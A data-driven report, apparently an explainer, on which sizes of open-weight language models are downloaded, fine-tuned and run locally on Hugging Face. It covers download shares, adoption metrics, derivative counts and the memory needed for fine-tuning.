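| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.4M |

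The smallest of these models has about 25 times as many downloads as the largest, and the four models under 10B parameters have 82% of the total. The models all have the same developer and are the same age, so neither developer nor age can explain the differences.

Automated tests may account for many of the downloads of Qwen3-0.6B. Without that model, the small models' share is still 73%. This suggests that tests of the smallest model are not the main reason small models lead, although tests may also use the 1.7B and 4B models.

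Larger models sometimes get more downloads than smaller ones. Qwen3-8B has more downloads than the 4B and 1.7B models, and Qwen3-32B has twice as many as Qwen3-14B. This may be because many people pick the largest model their hardware can run, and 8B and 32B suit common hardware particularly well. If so, the most popular sizes could change as memory gets cheaper or quantization improves.

Six small Qwen3 models, between 0.6B and 8B, also had slightly more downloads in February 2026 than all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. According to Lambert and Brand, the Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, including their quantized variants, and the six companies' models had 32.8 million.

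The previous generation had a similar pattern. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models of up to 7B had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's data, in which all Qwen models had fewer than 800 million downloads in total by the start of February 2026. The two projects process the hub's counts differently, so comparing shares within each source is safer than combining their totals.

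### Sorting by active size instead

The share of downloads that goes to large models depends heavily on whether size means total parameters or active parameters, the number used for each token. Of the twenty models over 100B in the top-ten lists, only four have more than 100 billion active parameters. These four, two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and two of Mistral Large, had 34 million downloads. Using active size instead of total size would lower the share of models over 100B from 8% to 1.5%.

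The share of small models would change much less, from 76% to 81%. Most of the increase would come from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 21B and 117B parameters in total but use only about 4B and 5B for each token. The larger one has almost half of the downloads in the 100–250B list.

Sorting models by total parameters better shows who can store them, while sorting by active parameters better shows how much computation each answer takes. A person with enough memory for gpt-oss-120b can run it with about as much computation as a small model, so a high total parameter count does not always prevent ordinary users from running a model.

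### Likes and downloads

Hugging Face users can also "like" a model, but only once per account, whereas a program can download the same model every few minutes. Hugging Face treats likes as a sign of community attention and warns that they do not always reflect use.

The summer 2026 report compared the 25 models downloaded most in 2026 with the 25 that had the most likes. Only one model was on both lists. The AI Wire notes that no model released in 2026 was among the top 25 by downloads, and that thirteen of those 25 dated from 2022. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 5,156 likes, or about one for every 300,000 downloads in seven months.

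New releases get likes much faster. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the hub, and nearly 19,000 in under three months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The three-month total is more than three times what all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has collected in years. Qwen3.8-27B is a medium model, and it set the record even though Alibaba opened a 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship in the same month.

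Among recent releases, a larger model can have more likes but fewer downloads than a smaller one. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked fifteen notable releases from mid-June to mid-July 2026, which had 4.3 million downloads and 11,200 likes in total. One model with 3.3B parameters had 2,007 likes and 1.85 million downloads. Another, with 753B, had twice as many likes (4,013) but less than a third of the downloads (513,000). Two models are too few to establish a general ratio, but a likely reason for the difference is that few of the people who like a 753B model have the hardware to run it.

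Downloads can also continue for longer than likes. According to Hugging Face, engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An old encoder can still be downloaded for years because software that depends on it keeps requesting the files, even if users no longer think about the model.

TheCUBE Research concludes that a model is adopted when it becomes part of software that runs continuously, rather than when it attracts attention. Downloads are an uneven measure of adoption because they miss most use on hosted services.

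Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, publishes almost nothing below 70B. Its latest large model, Kimi K3, quickly became popular on the hub after its release in July, but theCUBE Research reports that Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot in the first seven months of 2026. Few people seem to run Kimi models themselves, though many may use hosted versions.

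## Adjusting for model age, number of releases and outliers

Small models lead in total downloads partly because developers publish far more of them, and many are older and have had longer to collect downloads. A few breakout models, such as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, also add a great deal to the total. Small models still lead after adjustments for these effects, but by less. The most popular small models have roughly 5 to 13 times as many downloads as the most popular large ones, and in the first two weeks after release they have little or no lead.

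### The mean and the median download

The mean size of a downloaded model grew far more than the median between 2023 and 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports a mean of 827 million parameters in 2023, 1.76 billion in 2024 and 20.8 billion in 2025. The median, the size in the middle when all downloads are ordered by model size, rose from 326 million in 2023 to 406 million in 2025.

A toy example shows how the mean size of downloaded models can rise sharply while the median barely changes. Suppose people make ten downloads in 2023, nine of a 0.3B encoder and one of a 5B language model. The mean size is 0.77B and the median is 0.3B. In 2025 they make ten more, nine of a 0.4B encoder and one of a 200B language model. The mean is now 20.4B, but the median is 0.4B because nine of the ten downloads are still small encoders.

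Even fewer downloads of the largest models would be enough to raise the mean this far. If 3% of downloads were of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671B parameters, that model alone would bring the mean to about 20B. Mixture-of-experts models as a group had 1.6% of downloads in 2025, according to the same paper. If all of them had been as big as R1, they would have contributed about 11B of the 20.8B mean. The rest must come from other models well above the median size, or from errors in the size estimates. Only 23.6% of models had a recorded size, and the researchers estimated nearly all the others from their file sizes. A few bad estimates for very large models could change the mean a lot but would barely affect the median.

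Longpre and colleagues conclude that inequality is growing between "power users", who can host very large models, and typical developers, who can't. This is plausible, but the figures are counts of downloads, not users. A company that downloads one large model and fifty small encoders adds to both ends of the size distribution. Encoders also lower the median size, which makes the median a poor guide to which size of chatbot people prefer.

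The headline figure for this growth, a 17-fold increase, is easy to misread because the paper gives two baselines for it. The introduction compares 2025 with the average size in 2020, but the table of model characteristics compares 2025 with the whole period before it. The table's description fits the data, because dividing the 2025 mean of 20.8B by 17 gives about 1.2B, which lies between the means for 2023 and 2024. The mean for the years up to 2022 was 215 million, and growth from that level would be about 97-fold.

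The mean size of newly created models is larger than that of downloaded models and is rising faster, and the researchers suggest that deployment may lag development by more than a year. Most releases are small, but a few giant ones raise the mean, just as a few giant downloads raise the mean for downloaded models.

### Comparing the most popular models of each size

One way to adjust for the number of releases is to compare individual models instead of totals, as Hugging Face does in its spring 2026 report. Hugging Face says small models dominate partly because developers release so many of them. Citing Lambert and Brand's data, it reports that the median top-ten model of 1B to 9B has only about four times as many downloads as models above 100B.

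The top-ten lists that Lambert and Brand published for 23 May 2026 allow a rough check. The median of each list is the midpoint between its fifth and sixth models, so one breakout model has almost no effect on it.

| Small models | Median downloads | Ratio to 100–250B (median 4.6M) | Ratio to over 250B (median 10.3M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5B | 60.5M | 13 | 6 |
| 7–9B | 50.5M | 11 | 5 |

All four ratios are above 4. Merging the lists still gives a ratio of about six, because the ten most downloaded models from 1B to 9B have a median of 84.7 million downloads, compared with 13.9 million for the ten most downloaded models over 100B. Hugging Face published its claim two months before the date of these lists and may have used an earlier snapshot, or compared models at the same age. Its figure of "about four times" could have been right for that comparison, but it is too low for total downloads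 in May.

Lambert and Brand themselves give a much higher ratio, writing that a 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one. They offer this as an intuition rather than a measurement. The ratio varies widely between pairs of models, so a single pair is poor evidence of the overall gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for example, had 175 million downloads, which is 8.5 times as many as Llama-3.1-405B but 45 times as many as the version of that model that Meta tuned to follow instructions.

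Comparing top-ten lists also favors small models because more of them have been released. If there were 500 small models and 50 large ones, for example, the top ten would be the top 2% of the small models but the top 20% of the large ones. Limiting each list to ten stops the extra releases from adding to the total, but it doesn't remove this advantage. If the same percentage of each group were compared, the gap would probably be smaller than in the table, though the lists don't show by how much.

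### The Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to judge whether a new model is doing well for its size and age. They define it as

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C10(b, t)

where D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has accumulated t days after release. C10(b, t) is the cutoff for the model's size range b, which is the tenth-highest download count among reference models of that size at the same age. A score of 1 means that the model matches the tenth-ranked model, and a score of 2 means that it has twice as many downloads.

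Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads seven days after release. The cutoff for 1–5B models at that age was about 24,000, so the model's score was 166,000 / 24,000, or about 7. By day 60 it had 6.3 million downloads and was still gaining them quickly, but the cutoff had risen to about 1.5 million, so its score had fallen to about 4.

The tenth-ranked model's download count is a better baseline than the mean, which breakout models inflate. In the 1–5B range, according to Lambert and Brand, a single breakout can raise the mean to around ten times the median. Compared with that mean, every other model would look like a failure. The tenth-highest count hardly changes if the leader's downloads double.

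OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads at 180 days and a score of about 20, one of the highest. DeepSeek OCR, a 3B model that reads text from images, had 21.4 million downloads at the same age but scored 2.3. The scores differ nearly ninefold because the tenth-ranked model of 100–250B had about 1.1 million downloads, while the tenth-ranked model of 1–5B had 9.3 million.

RAM can't show which size people use most because it ranks models within a size range. A high score for a large model means only that it had many downloads compared with other large models. If every 400B model got ten times as many downloads at every age, the cutoff would rise by the same factor and their scores would stay the same.

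Early scores can also be misleading. Lambert and Brand call DeepSeek V3.2 an underperformer because it had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, for a score of 0.59. But their list for 23 May, when the model was less than 180 days old, shows it with 16 million downloads, in fourth place among models over 250B. It must have gained more than 15 million downloads in under three months. The increase could be a late surge in use or a burst of automatic requests, which the researchers had stopped filtering out by then.

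RAM also misses most hosted use, as any measure based on downloads does. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models from Lambert's newsletter, lists a 770B preview model from the Chinese company Tencent that had 6,400 downloads in September 2026 and a RAM score of 0.06 at seven days. But OpenRouter was handling 1.9 trillion tokens a day for it. Zhipu's 320B model GLM-5.3-Flash had nearly the same traffic (1.8 trillion tokens a day) and a score of 4.94, about 80 times as high.

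### Comparing sizes at the same age

The cutoffs are more useful than the scores for comparing sizes, because they give the downloads of a similarly ranked model in each range at a fixed age. Lambert and Brand publish some of them directly. The others follow from dividing a model's downloads by its score:

| Days after release | 1–5B | 10–50B | 100–250B | Over 250B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 | 79,000 | 22,000 | 61,000 |
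| 14 | 84,000 | 173,000 | 77,000 | 112,000 |
| 30 | 500,000 | 620,000 | 206,000 | 218,000 |
| 60 | 1.5M | 1.4M | 475,000 | 730,000 |
| 90 | 3.4M | 1.4M | 475,000 | 1.1M |
| 180 | 9.3M | not available | 1.1M | 1.1M |

After a week, the cutoff for models over 250B is two and a half times that for 1–5B models. The small models are ahead by day 30, and by day 180 they have more than eight times as many downloads. This is probably because a flagship attracts attention at launch, while a small model keeps gaining downloads as programmers build it into software and automated tests.

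The table probably exaggerates both the large models' early lead and the small models' later one, because it compares models at the same age even though they were released at different times. Several of the popular small models came out in 2024, when far fewer people downloaded open models, while many of the largest came out in 2025 or 2026. Total downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a recent model had a much bigger potential audience in its first week.

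Recent models drop out of the comparison at later ages. Only models that are at least 180 days old can contribute to the 180-day cutoff, which may leave out some of the most popular new flagships. The cutoff could then fall from one age to the next, even though a model's total downloads should only rise. Lambert and Brand carry the earlier value forward when this happens, which probably explains the repeated values in the table, such as 475,000 for 100–250B at both 60 and 90 days.

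Comparing the Qwen3.5 models with each other avoids most of these problems, because Alibaba began releasing them in February 2026 and they were available to much the same audience. After 60 days, the 4B model had 6.3 million downloads, the 122B model had 3.2 million and the 397B model had 4.2 million. The 4B model therefore had only 1.5 times as many downloads as the 397B model. A medium model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had 12.7 million, about twice as many as the 4B model, perhaps because its small number of active parameters makes it fast to run.

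The gap is much wider in the previous generation. Thirteen months after release, Qwen3-4B had more than ten times as many downloads as Qwen3-235B-A22B. Either the gap widens with age or large models have become more popular relative to small ones. The next few weeks of Qwen3.5 data support the first explanation. The 397B model had 6.4 million downloads at 90 days, while the 4B model's public count reached 19.7 million in early June, when it was a little over three months old. The 4B model's lead had doubled to about 3 to 1, although Hugging Face's downward revisions that month make the exact ratio uncertain.

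However, age limits don't correct unreliable download counts. The Qwen2.5 total from Praas and colleagues is already hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's data. It covers only downloads within a year of each model's release, which makes the disagreement even larger.

### Size mix by laboratory

The balance between downloads of small and large models also depends on which laboratories are popular, because they publish models of very different sizes. In 2026, models over 70B made up nearly all of MiniMax's downloads, 88% of Moonshot's, 55% of DeepSeek's and almost none of Google's.

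These shares mostly reflect what each lab has released. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrate on large models, while none of Google's models appears in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists above 50B. The supply of large models also differs by country. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model in each month had between 754B and 2.78T parameters, according to 腾讯科技's account of Hugging Face's summer report. In five of those months, no original American model reached 130B.

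DeepSeek is a more informative case because it has popular models of several sizes. Its 32B model based on Qwen had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, about the same as the 671B R1, and DeepSeek OCR was close behind. But more than half of DeepSeek's downloads in 2026 were of models over 70B. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the success of DeepSeek's large models one of the most surprising things in the data, and describes large models as Qwen's weakness. In the May list of models over 250B, four DeepSeek models, two versions each of V3 and R1, had 55 million downloads between them, while the only Qwen model on it had 3.8 million.

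Small models' lead therefore varies between laboratories. A developer known for its flagship can get most of its downloads from large models. However, DeepSeek has never offered a full range like Qwen's, and its smaller models are mostly specialised tools or adaptations of other companies' models.

A laboratory's total downloads can also be a poor guide to how widely its large models have spread. Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 by mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot had perhaps 55 million, if Alibaba's figure of 3 billion for Qwen is right and Qwen had about 55 times as many as Moonshot. If 88% of Moonshot's downloads were of models over 70B, that would be about 48 million, far more than Google had for models of that size, although Google had over seven times as many downloads overall.

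## Which model sizes are modified most

People seem to modify small models most, and they probably modify 7B and 8B models more than the very smallest. The evidence is less complete than it is for downloads. Hugging Face and others have published large totals of derivatives by model family, but the counts by size cover only a handful of models.

### How Hugging Face records a derivative

Someone who uploads a derivative can name its parent in the metadata, the structured text that accompanies the model. Hugging Face stores the parent's name in a base_model tag. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, should have the tag "base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct". Adapters, merges and quantized models have their own versions of the tag. Hugging Face uses the tags to build the "model tree" on each model's page, which shows the model's ancestors and the number of direct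 derivatives of each type.

The tree omits models that aren't tagged with their base model. Hugging Face staff sometimes supply missing tags. In *add base_model metadata*, davanstrien did this for an Unsloth model that was absent from the tree of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Unsloth accepted the change. It is unclear how many other models are still missing from their trees.

Some tags are wrong, and others belong to models that nobody has really modified:

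- Unsloth's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B Instruct* is a copy of Meta's model at ordinary 16-bit precision, but the hub counts it as a quantized version.
- Intel's *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-AutoRound-Recipe* counts as a fine-tune, although AutoRound is a quantization tool.
- ehristoforu's *QwenQwen2.5 7B IT* merges Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with itself. The merging method adds up the models' differences from a base, and here there are none, so the result should be the original model. The hub counts it as a fine-tune.
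- githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* counts as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its description is empty and its page gives its size as 333,000 parameters.
- ak08dattt's *ak08* also has an empty description, and the hub can't tell which software library it needs. It still counts as a fine-tune of an Nvidia model that descends from Llama-3.1-70B.

Five pages are too few to show how common such cases are, but derivative counts measure uploads, some of which leave the model unchanged.

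A count of derivatives by size also has to use the parent model's size, because an adapter's files contain only the parameters it adds. An adapter for a 9B model may add fewer than 20 million. Sorting derivatives by their own size would put most adapters in the under-1B range and greatly overstate how often the smallest models are modified.

### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million public models then on the hub. In each tree, lines run from each parent model to the models made from it.

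One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, whose tree had 147 models, including the original. The original had 18 direct derivatives, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and the descendants of those two made up the rest of the tree, which went down five generations. The counter on Granite's page would include only the 18 direct derivatives and leave out the other 128, or 88% of the total. This percentage can't be used to correct the counts for other models, because their trees have different shapes.

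The ten largest trees grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Comparing an old model with a new one can therefore be misleading, because the old one may already have nearly all the derivatives it will ever get.

The paper mainly examined what derivatives inherit. It compared the metadata text of pairs of models linked by fine-tuning, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs. More surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent.

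This can happen when many people make the same changes. If a company releases a multilingual model under its own restrictive licence, and two strangers each fine-tune it for English and release the result under a permissive licence, their models share two traits that the parent lacks. Laufer and colleagues found drifts of this kind across the hub, toward permissive licences (sometimes against the parent's terms), English only, and shorter descriptions with more automatically generated text. About a third of all models had no description at all. Someone who downloads a fine-tune of a fine-tune may know very little about how its makers trained it.

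The comparison uses metadata, so it shows how people label and license their models but little about how the models behave. It also doesn't show which sizes are modified most, because the metadata fields that the study describes include task, licence, language and library but not parameter count. The model with the most direct derivatives on the whole hub was FLUX.1-dev, a medium-sized model with about 12 billion parameters that generates images rather than text.

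### Five totals for Qwen

Published totals of Qwen derivatives in 2026 range from 113,000 to 300,000:

| Published | Derivatives | Source | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face | Models in the Qwen family |
| March 2026 | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face | Every model with a Qwen tag |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | "Qwen-based" models |
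| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Alibaba, quoted by Fortune | Not stated |
| December 2026 | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | Models built on Qwen |

The three lower figures probably follow the same rule. According to the passage Constellation Research quotes, Qwen gained about 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Three more months at that pace would raise 151,448 to between 168,000 and 171,000 by the end of October, close to the figure 凤凰网 reported. The March figure also fits if Hugging Face counted the derivatives in January.

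Alibaba's total is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. A looser counting rule could explain much of the gap. In March, counting every Qwen tag gave about 1.8 times as many models as the narrower rule, and the same ratio in August would give about 268,000. Derivatives on other hubs, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, might account for the rest. Alibaba gave its figure in an emailed statement and has an interest in a high number, so Hugging Face's count is safer to use.

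Counting rules matter less when comparing model families if the same organization counts them all. In August, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone. Those ratios imply about 58,000 derivatives for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Google had 82,506. These totals include many repackaged models, such as The AI Wire's 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models.

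Lambert and Brand apply a much stricter rule. They exclude both GGUF files and MLX files, a similar format for Apple computers. They count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is one of the language models they track. By this rule, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

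The 69% is a share of one month's uploads, so it can't be compared with the cumulative totals. It may be unusually high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. The five-download filter is also imperfect. They attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that passed it, which weakens their claim that Qwen was already the leading base model by then.

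The monthly shares suggest that large models are modified less, relative to their downloads, than small ones. Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, but Chinese laboratories other than Alibaba contributed only about one percentage point of that. These laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which are known mainly for large models. By March they had about 18% of all downloads of Chinese models since late 2023, so people evidently download their models much more readily than they publish modified versions. Size is the most likely reason, though Qwen's new release and its long-standing popularity with people who fine-tune must also have contributed.

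### Counts by size

A full breakdown would require someone to match every base_model tag to the parent's parameter count. The hub's public metadata makes this possible, but there does not seem to be a published breakdown of this kind. The available counts come from one research census and a few model pages:

| Parent | Size | Count | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four popular bases | 1–2B | About 2,700 derivatives | January 2026 |
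| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 754 direct fine-tunes | March 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | 2,625 direct fine-tunes | June 2026 |
| Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 70B | 62 direct fine-tunes | April 2025 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70B | 116 direct quantized copies | April 2026 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (apparently) | 70B | 89 direct fine-tunes | May 2026 |

The first row comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). To find public fine-tunes for testing a safety patch, they ranked 1–2B text-generation models from after September 2024 by number of derivatives. They focused on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned.

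Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had almost as many direct fine-tunes as these four models had derivatives. The 7B count was taken five months later, and that model had been available for longer than most of the four, but the count leaves out all adapters, merges and quantized copies. This rough comparison suggests that people who modify models do not simply pick the smallest one available, even though Qwen3-0.6B has more downloads than any other size in its generation.

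The gap between 7B and 70B is much larger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had about 30 times as many direct fine-tunes as the 70B Llama, in counts taken less than a month apart. Part of this gap must be due to the model family, because Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama overall. Dividing by 4.7 leaves a gap of about six to one, but that probably overcorrects, since Qwen's total is spread over hundreds of models.

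Both numbers also include only direct fine-tunes. The 70B Llama has many indirect ones, including at least 62 derived from Nvidia's version, and some of the 7B Qwen's 2,625 direct fine-tunes will have been fine-tuned further too.

The counts above include only one size each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of family. Same-day counts for Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B, or for Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B, would be better evidence, because the developer, release date and licence would be nearly the same for each size. The model pages show current counts, so anyone making the comparison has to record all the sizes on the same day.

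The 70B Llama had more quantized copies (116) than fine-tunes (89). Much of the modification at that size consists of making the model small enough to run. A single total for all derivatives would not show this.

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) offers some support for the prominence of 7B and 8B models. It fits growth curves to the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions, which include four versions of Llama 8B, the 7B models of two Qwen generations and Google's gemma-7b. The list also includes smaller models, such as Qwen1.5-1.8B. It reflects Hugging Face in early 2025, before Qwen3 was released.

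*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face's model pages, found that questions about fine-tuning were concentrated on smaller models, while users of bigger models ran into hardware limits. These discussions are an imperfect guide to which models are modified, since companies with their own engineers are less likely to ask for help publicly.

The largest count of adapters groups them by model family, not by size. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues collected metadata on about 835,000 models and found 50,465 adapters and similar add-ons, including 13,421 for Qwen and 6,679 for Llama. The hub had more than twice as many models by August 2025, so the data must be older or incomplete.

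A single project can add hundreds of modified models at one size simply because of the hardware it has. One research team made 331 fine-tuned versions of four 7–8B models. The team chose that size because it had to share university GPUs with 40 GB of memory each and judged substantially larger models impractical.

Those experiments also show why the number of modified models matters for safety, because a developer can't fully predict from tests of the original 7B model how modified versions will handle harmful requests. Taraghi and colleagues trained the models on harmless data, mostly ordinary conversations, and still found changes in how they handled such requests. Safety fell most in Google's Gemma, stayed fairly stable in Llama and improved slightly in Qwen. LoRA, which accounted for about 96% of the adapters on the hub, was among the safer methods.

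### Why cost favors small models

Training takes more memory than running a model, because the computer also has to store information about how to change each parameter. The amounts below are for a common setup with Adam, a standard training method.

Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which indicates the direction in which to change it, takes another 2. Adam also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. An 8B model, which has 8 billion parameters, therefore needs about 128 GB.

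An adapter avoids most of this because the original parameters stay fixed and need only 2 bytes each. LoRA works on the large tables of numbers, or matrices, that make up most of a model. For a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, it trains two thin matrices, *d* × *r* and *r* × *k*, and adds their product to the original. The number of trained parameters falls from *dk* to *r*(*d* + *k*). If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and the rank, *r*, is 16, it falls from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

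Adapters make up an even smaller share of a whole model's parameters if they cover only some of its matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained adapters for parts of Google's 9B Gemma 2 model. At rank 16 they had 17.9 million parameters, or 0.193% of the total, and doubling the rank doubled the parameter count. If adapters add 0.2% more parameters and each added parameter needs the full 16 bytes, they take up about 0.03 bytes of memory per original parameter.

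The third method combines an adapter with quantization. It stores each fixed parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, and keeps the adapter at its normal precision.

| Method | Bytes per parameter | 8B | 70B | 400B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | 6,400 GB |
| Adapter | 2.03 | 16 GB | 142 GB | 813 GB |
| Adapter on a 4-bit model | 0.53 | 4 GB | 37 GB | 213 GB |

A powerful consumer graphics card has about 24 GB of memory, and a data-center GPU often has 80 GB. The consumer card can fine-tune an 8B model with an adapter, even without quantization. The same method needs two data-center GPUs for a 70B model and eleven for a 400B model. Full fine-tuning of a 400B model takes eighty data-center GPUs.

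Training needs more memory than the table shows, because the table leaves out the intermediate results stored during training. These grow with the length of the texts and the number processed at once. A 4-bit 70B model with an adapter would fit on two consumer cards with about 11 GB to spare, but long texts could easily use that up. Some programs move part of the data to ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower.

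These numbers help explain why 7B and 8B models are so popular as bases. These models are more capable than 1B models and are about the largest that one consumer card can train with an ordinary adapter. Unsloth seems to expect its users to train models of about this size. Its page for the 70B Llama advertises ready-made training notebooks for Google's Colab service, including notebooks for Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Gemma 9B.

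Quantization lets people afford to modify larger models. Training an adapter on an unquantized 70B model takes more memory than full fine-tuning of an 8B model, but a quantized 70B model fits on a single data-center GPU, which many small companies could rent for a few hours. Small base models therefore dominate partly because of price and tools, and their lead could shrink as both improve. Whichever method people used, a 400B model would still need fifty times as much memory as an 8B model.

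Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model still takes a lot of memory, because training requires access to every expert. The weights of the open 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen would take up 1,200 GB at 4 bits per parameter, not counting an adapter.

### Large models that companies adapt

Companies with enough hardware do modify large models. Most of the open models over 100B parameters that American organizations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to Tencent Tech's (腾讯科技) account of Hugging Face's summer report. The main original American models of that size were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

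This is evidence about where American large models come from, not about how often large models are modified. Nvidia and AMD published the most new models in those months, somewhat more than 200 each. Even if all of these were adapted large models, together they would equal only two or three days of new Qwen derivatives.

Some of the adaptations were fine-tunes, but many were quantized copies, conversions to other file formats or versions adjusted for particular chips. These copies can make a model available to more people, but they are meant to behave like the original. AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models, presumably to show that they run well on its hardware.

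The number of derivatives is also a poor measure of how many people use each one. A single quantized copy of a flagship may have thousands of users, while most fine-tunes of a 7B model probably have very few. Downloads suggest that modified models together get substantial use. Hugging Face reports that independent developers, many of whom quantize and adapt other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. That figure covers all kinds of models, including encoders, and doesn't separate derivatives by size.

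### Modifications without a public record

All these counts miss unpublished derivatives. A bank that fine-tunes a 70B model on its customers' letters has good reasons to keep it private, because the model might reveal parts of the letters. A student who fine-tunes a 1B model for a course has much less to lose by uploading it, and may want the credit.

This probably makes the public record lean toward small models, because the organizations that can afford to train large ones often have secrets to protect. The size of the bias is unknown. Companies also privately fine-tune small models to save money on simple tasks they repeat millions of times, and these models could far outnumber private versions of flagship models.

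Fine-tuning services add to the uncertainty, because a model fine-tuned this way appears on the hub only if the customer uploads it. The customer supplies the training data and the service trains the model on its own GPUs, so the customer doesn't need the memory listed in the table. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, is built entirely on open-weight models, according to Hugging Face. A service can spread the cost of its hardware over many customers, which lowers the barrier to fine-tuning most for large models.

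Quantizing a model for private use leaves as little trace as fine-tuning one privately. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face ran a quantized version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze attack code after closed models had refused to do it. If the company made that version itself and kept it private, no count of derivative models would include it, and the public would know about the modification only because the company described it.

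## Which model sizes are run on personal machines

People who run open models on their own computers mostly seem to choose models between 1B and 14B parameters, compressed to about four bits per parameter. Models of around 30B also fit on a good graphics card and are probably becoming more common. The evidence comes from download totals, installation counts and scans of servers left open to the internet, none of which show what people do with a model on an ordinary laptop.

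### From release to laptop

Developers usually publish models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so an 8B model takes up 16 GB. Many laptops have no more memory than that. To run the model on a laptop, someone usually has to convert it to another format and quantize it.

Many local programs build on llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov wrote in 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models without Nvidia hardware. Willison (2026) recalls running the 7B model on a laptop one night and the 13B model the next morning. A script included with llama.cpp copies the developer's parameters, vocabulary and settings into a GGUF file, and a second program then quantizes the parameters.

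In a simplified version of four-bit quantization, a program might compress a block of 32 parameters with values from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so the program divides the range into fifteen steps of 0.05. It rounds a parameter of 0.12 to 0.10, which is eight steps above the minimum, and stores the number 8. It also stores the block's minimum and step size, so the file needs slightly more than four bits per parameter. Rounding errors like the 0.02 here are why quantization can lower a model's quality.

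Apple's MLX framework runs models on Macs, where the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. A Mac with 64 GB of memory can therefore load models that would not fit on a 24 GB graphics card. As with GGUF, someone has to convert the developer's files first.

The user then needs a program to run the model. People usually run llama.cpp itself from the command line, while LM Studio has a chat window and Ollama can download and start a model with one command. Hugging Face has search filters for all three programs and for GGUF and MLX files.

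### Who converts the models

Model developers do very little of the conversion themselves. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire. The number of repositories (model folders) labelled as GGUF grew by 464% in seven months of 2026, while those labelled for Transformers grew by 16%. These are counts of uploads, and one popular model can have dozens of conversions. Some of the growth could come from better labelling.

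Downloads of converted models are high too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* lists three repackaging groups that together had over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The largest is LM Studio's account, lmstudio-community, with 16.4%. The others are mlx-community (2.6%) and comfy (5.4%), which prepares files for a program that generates images and video. Without comfy, the share is 19%, about twice DeepSeek's 9.6% and four times Qwen's 4.6%.

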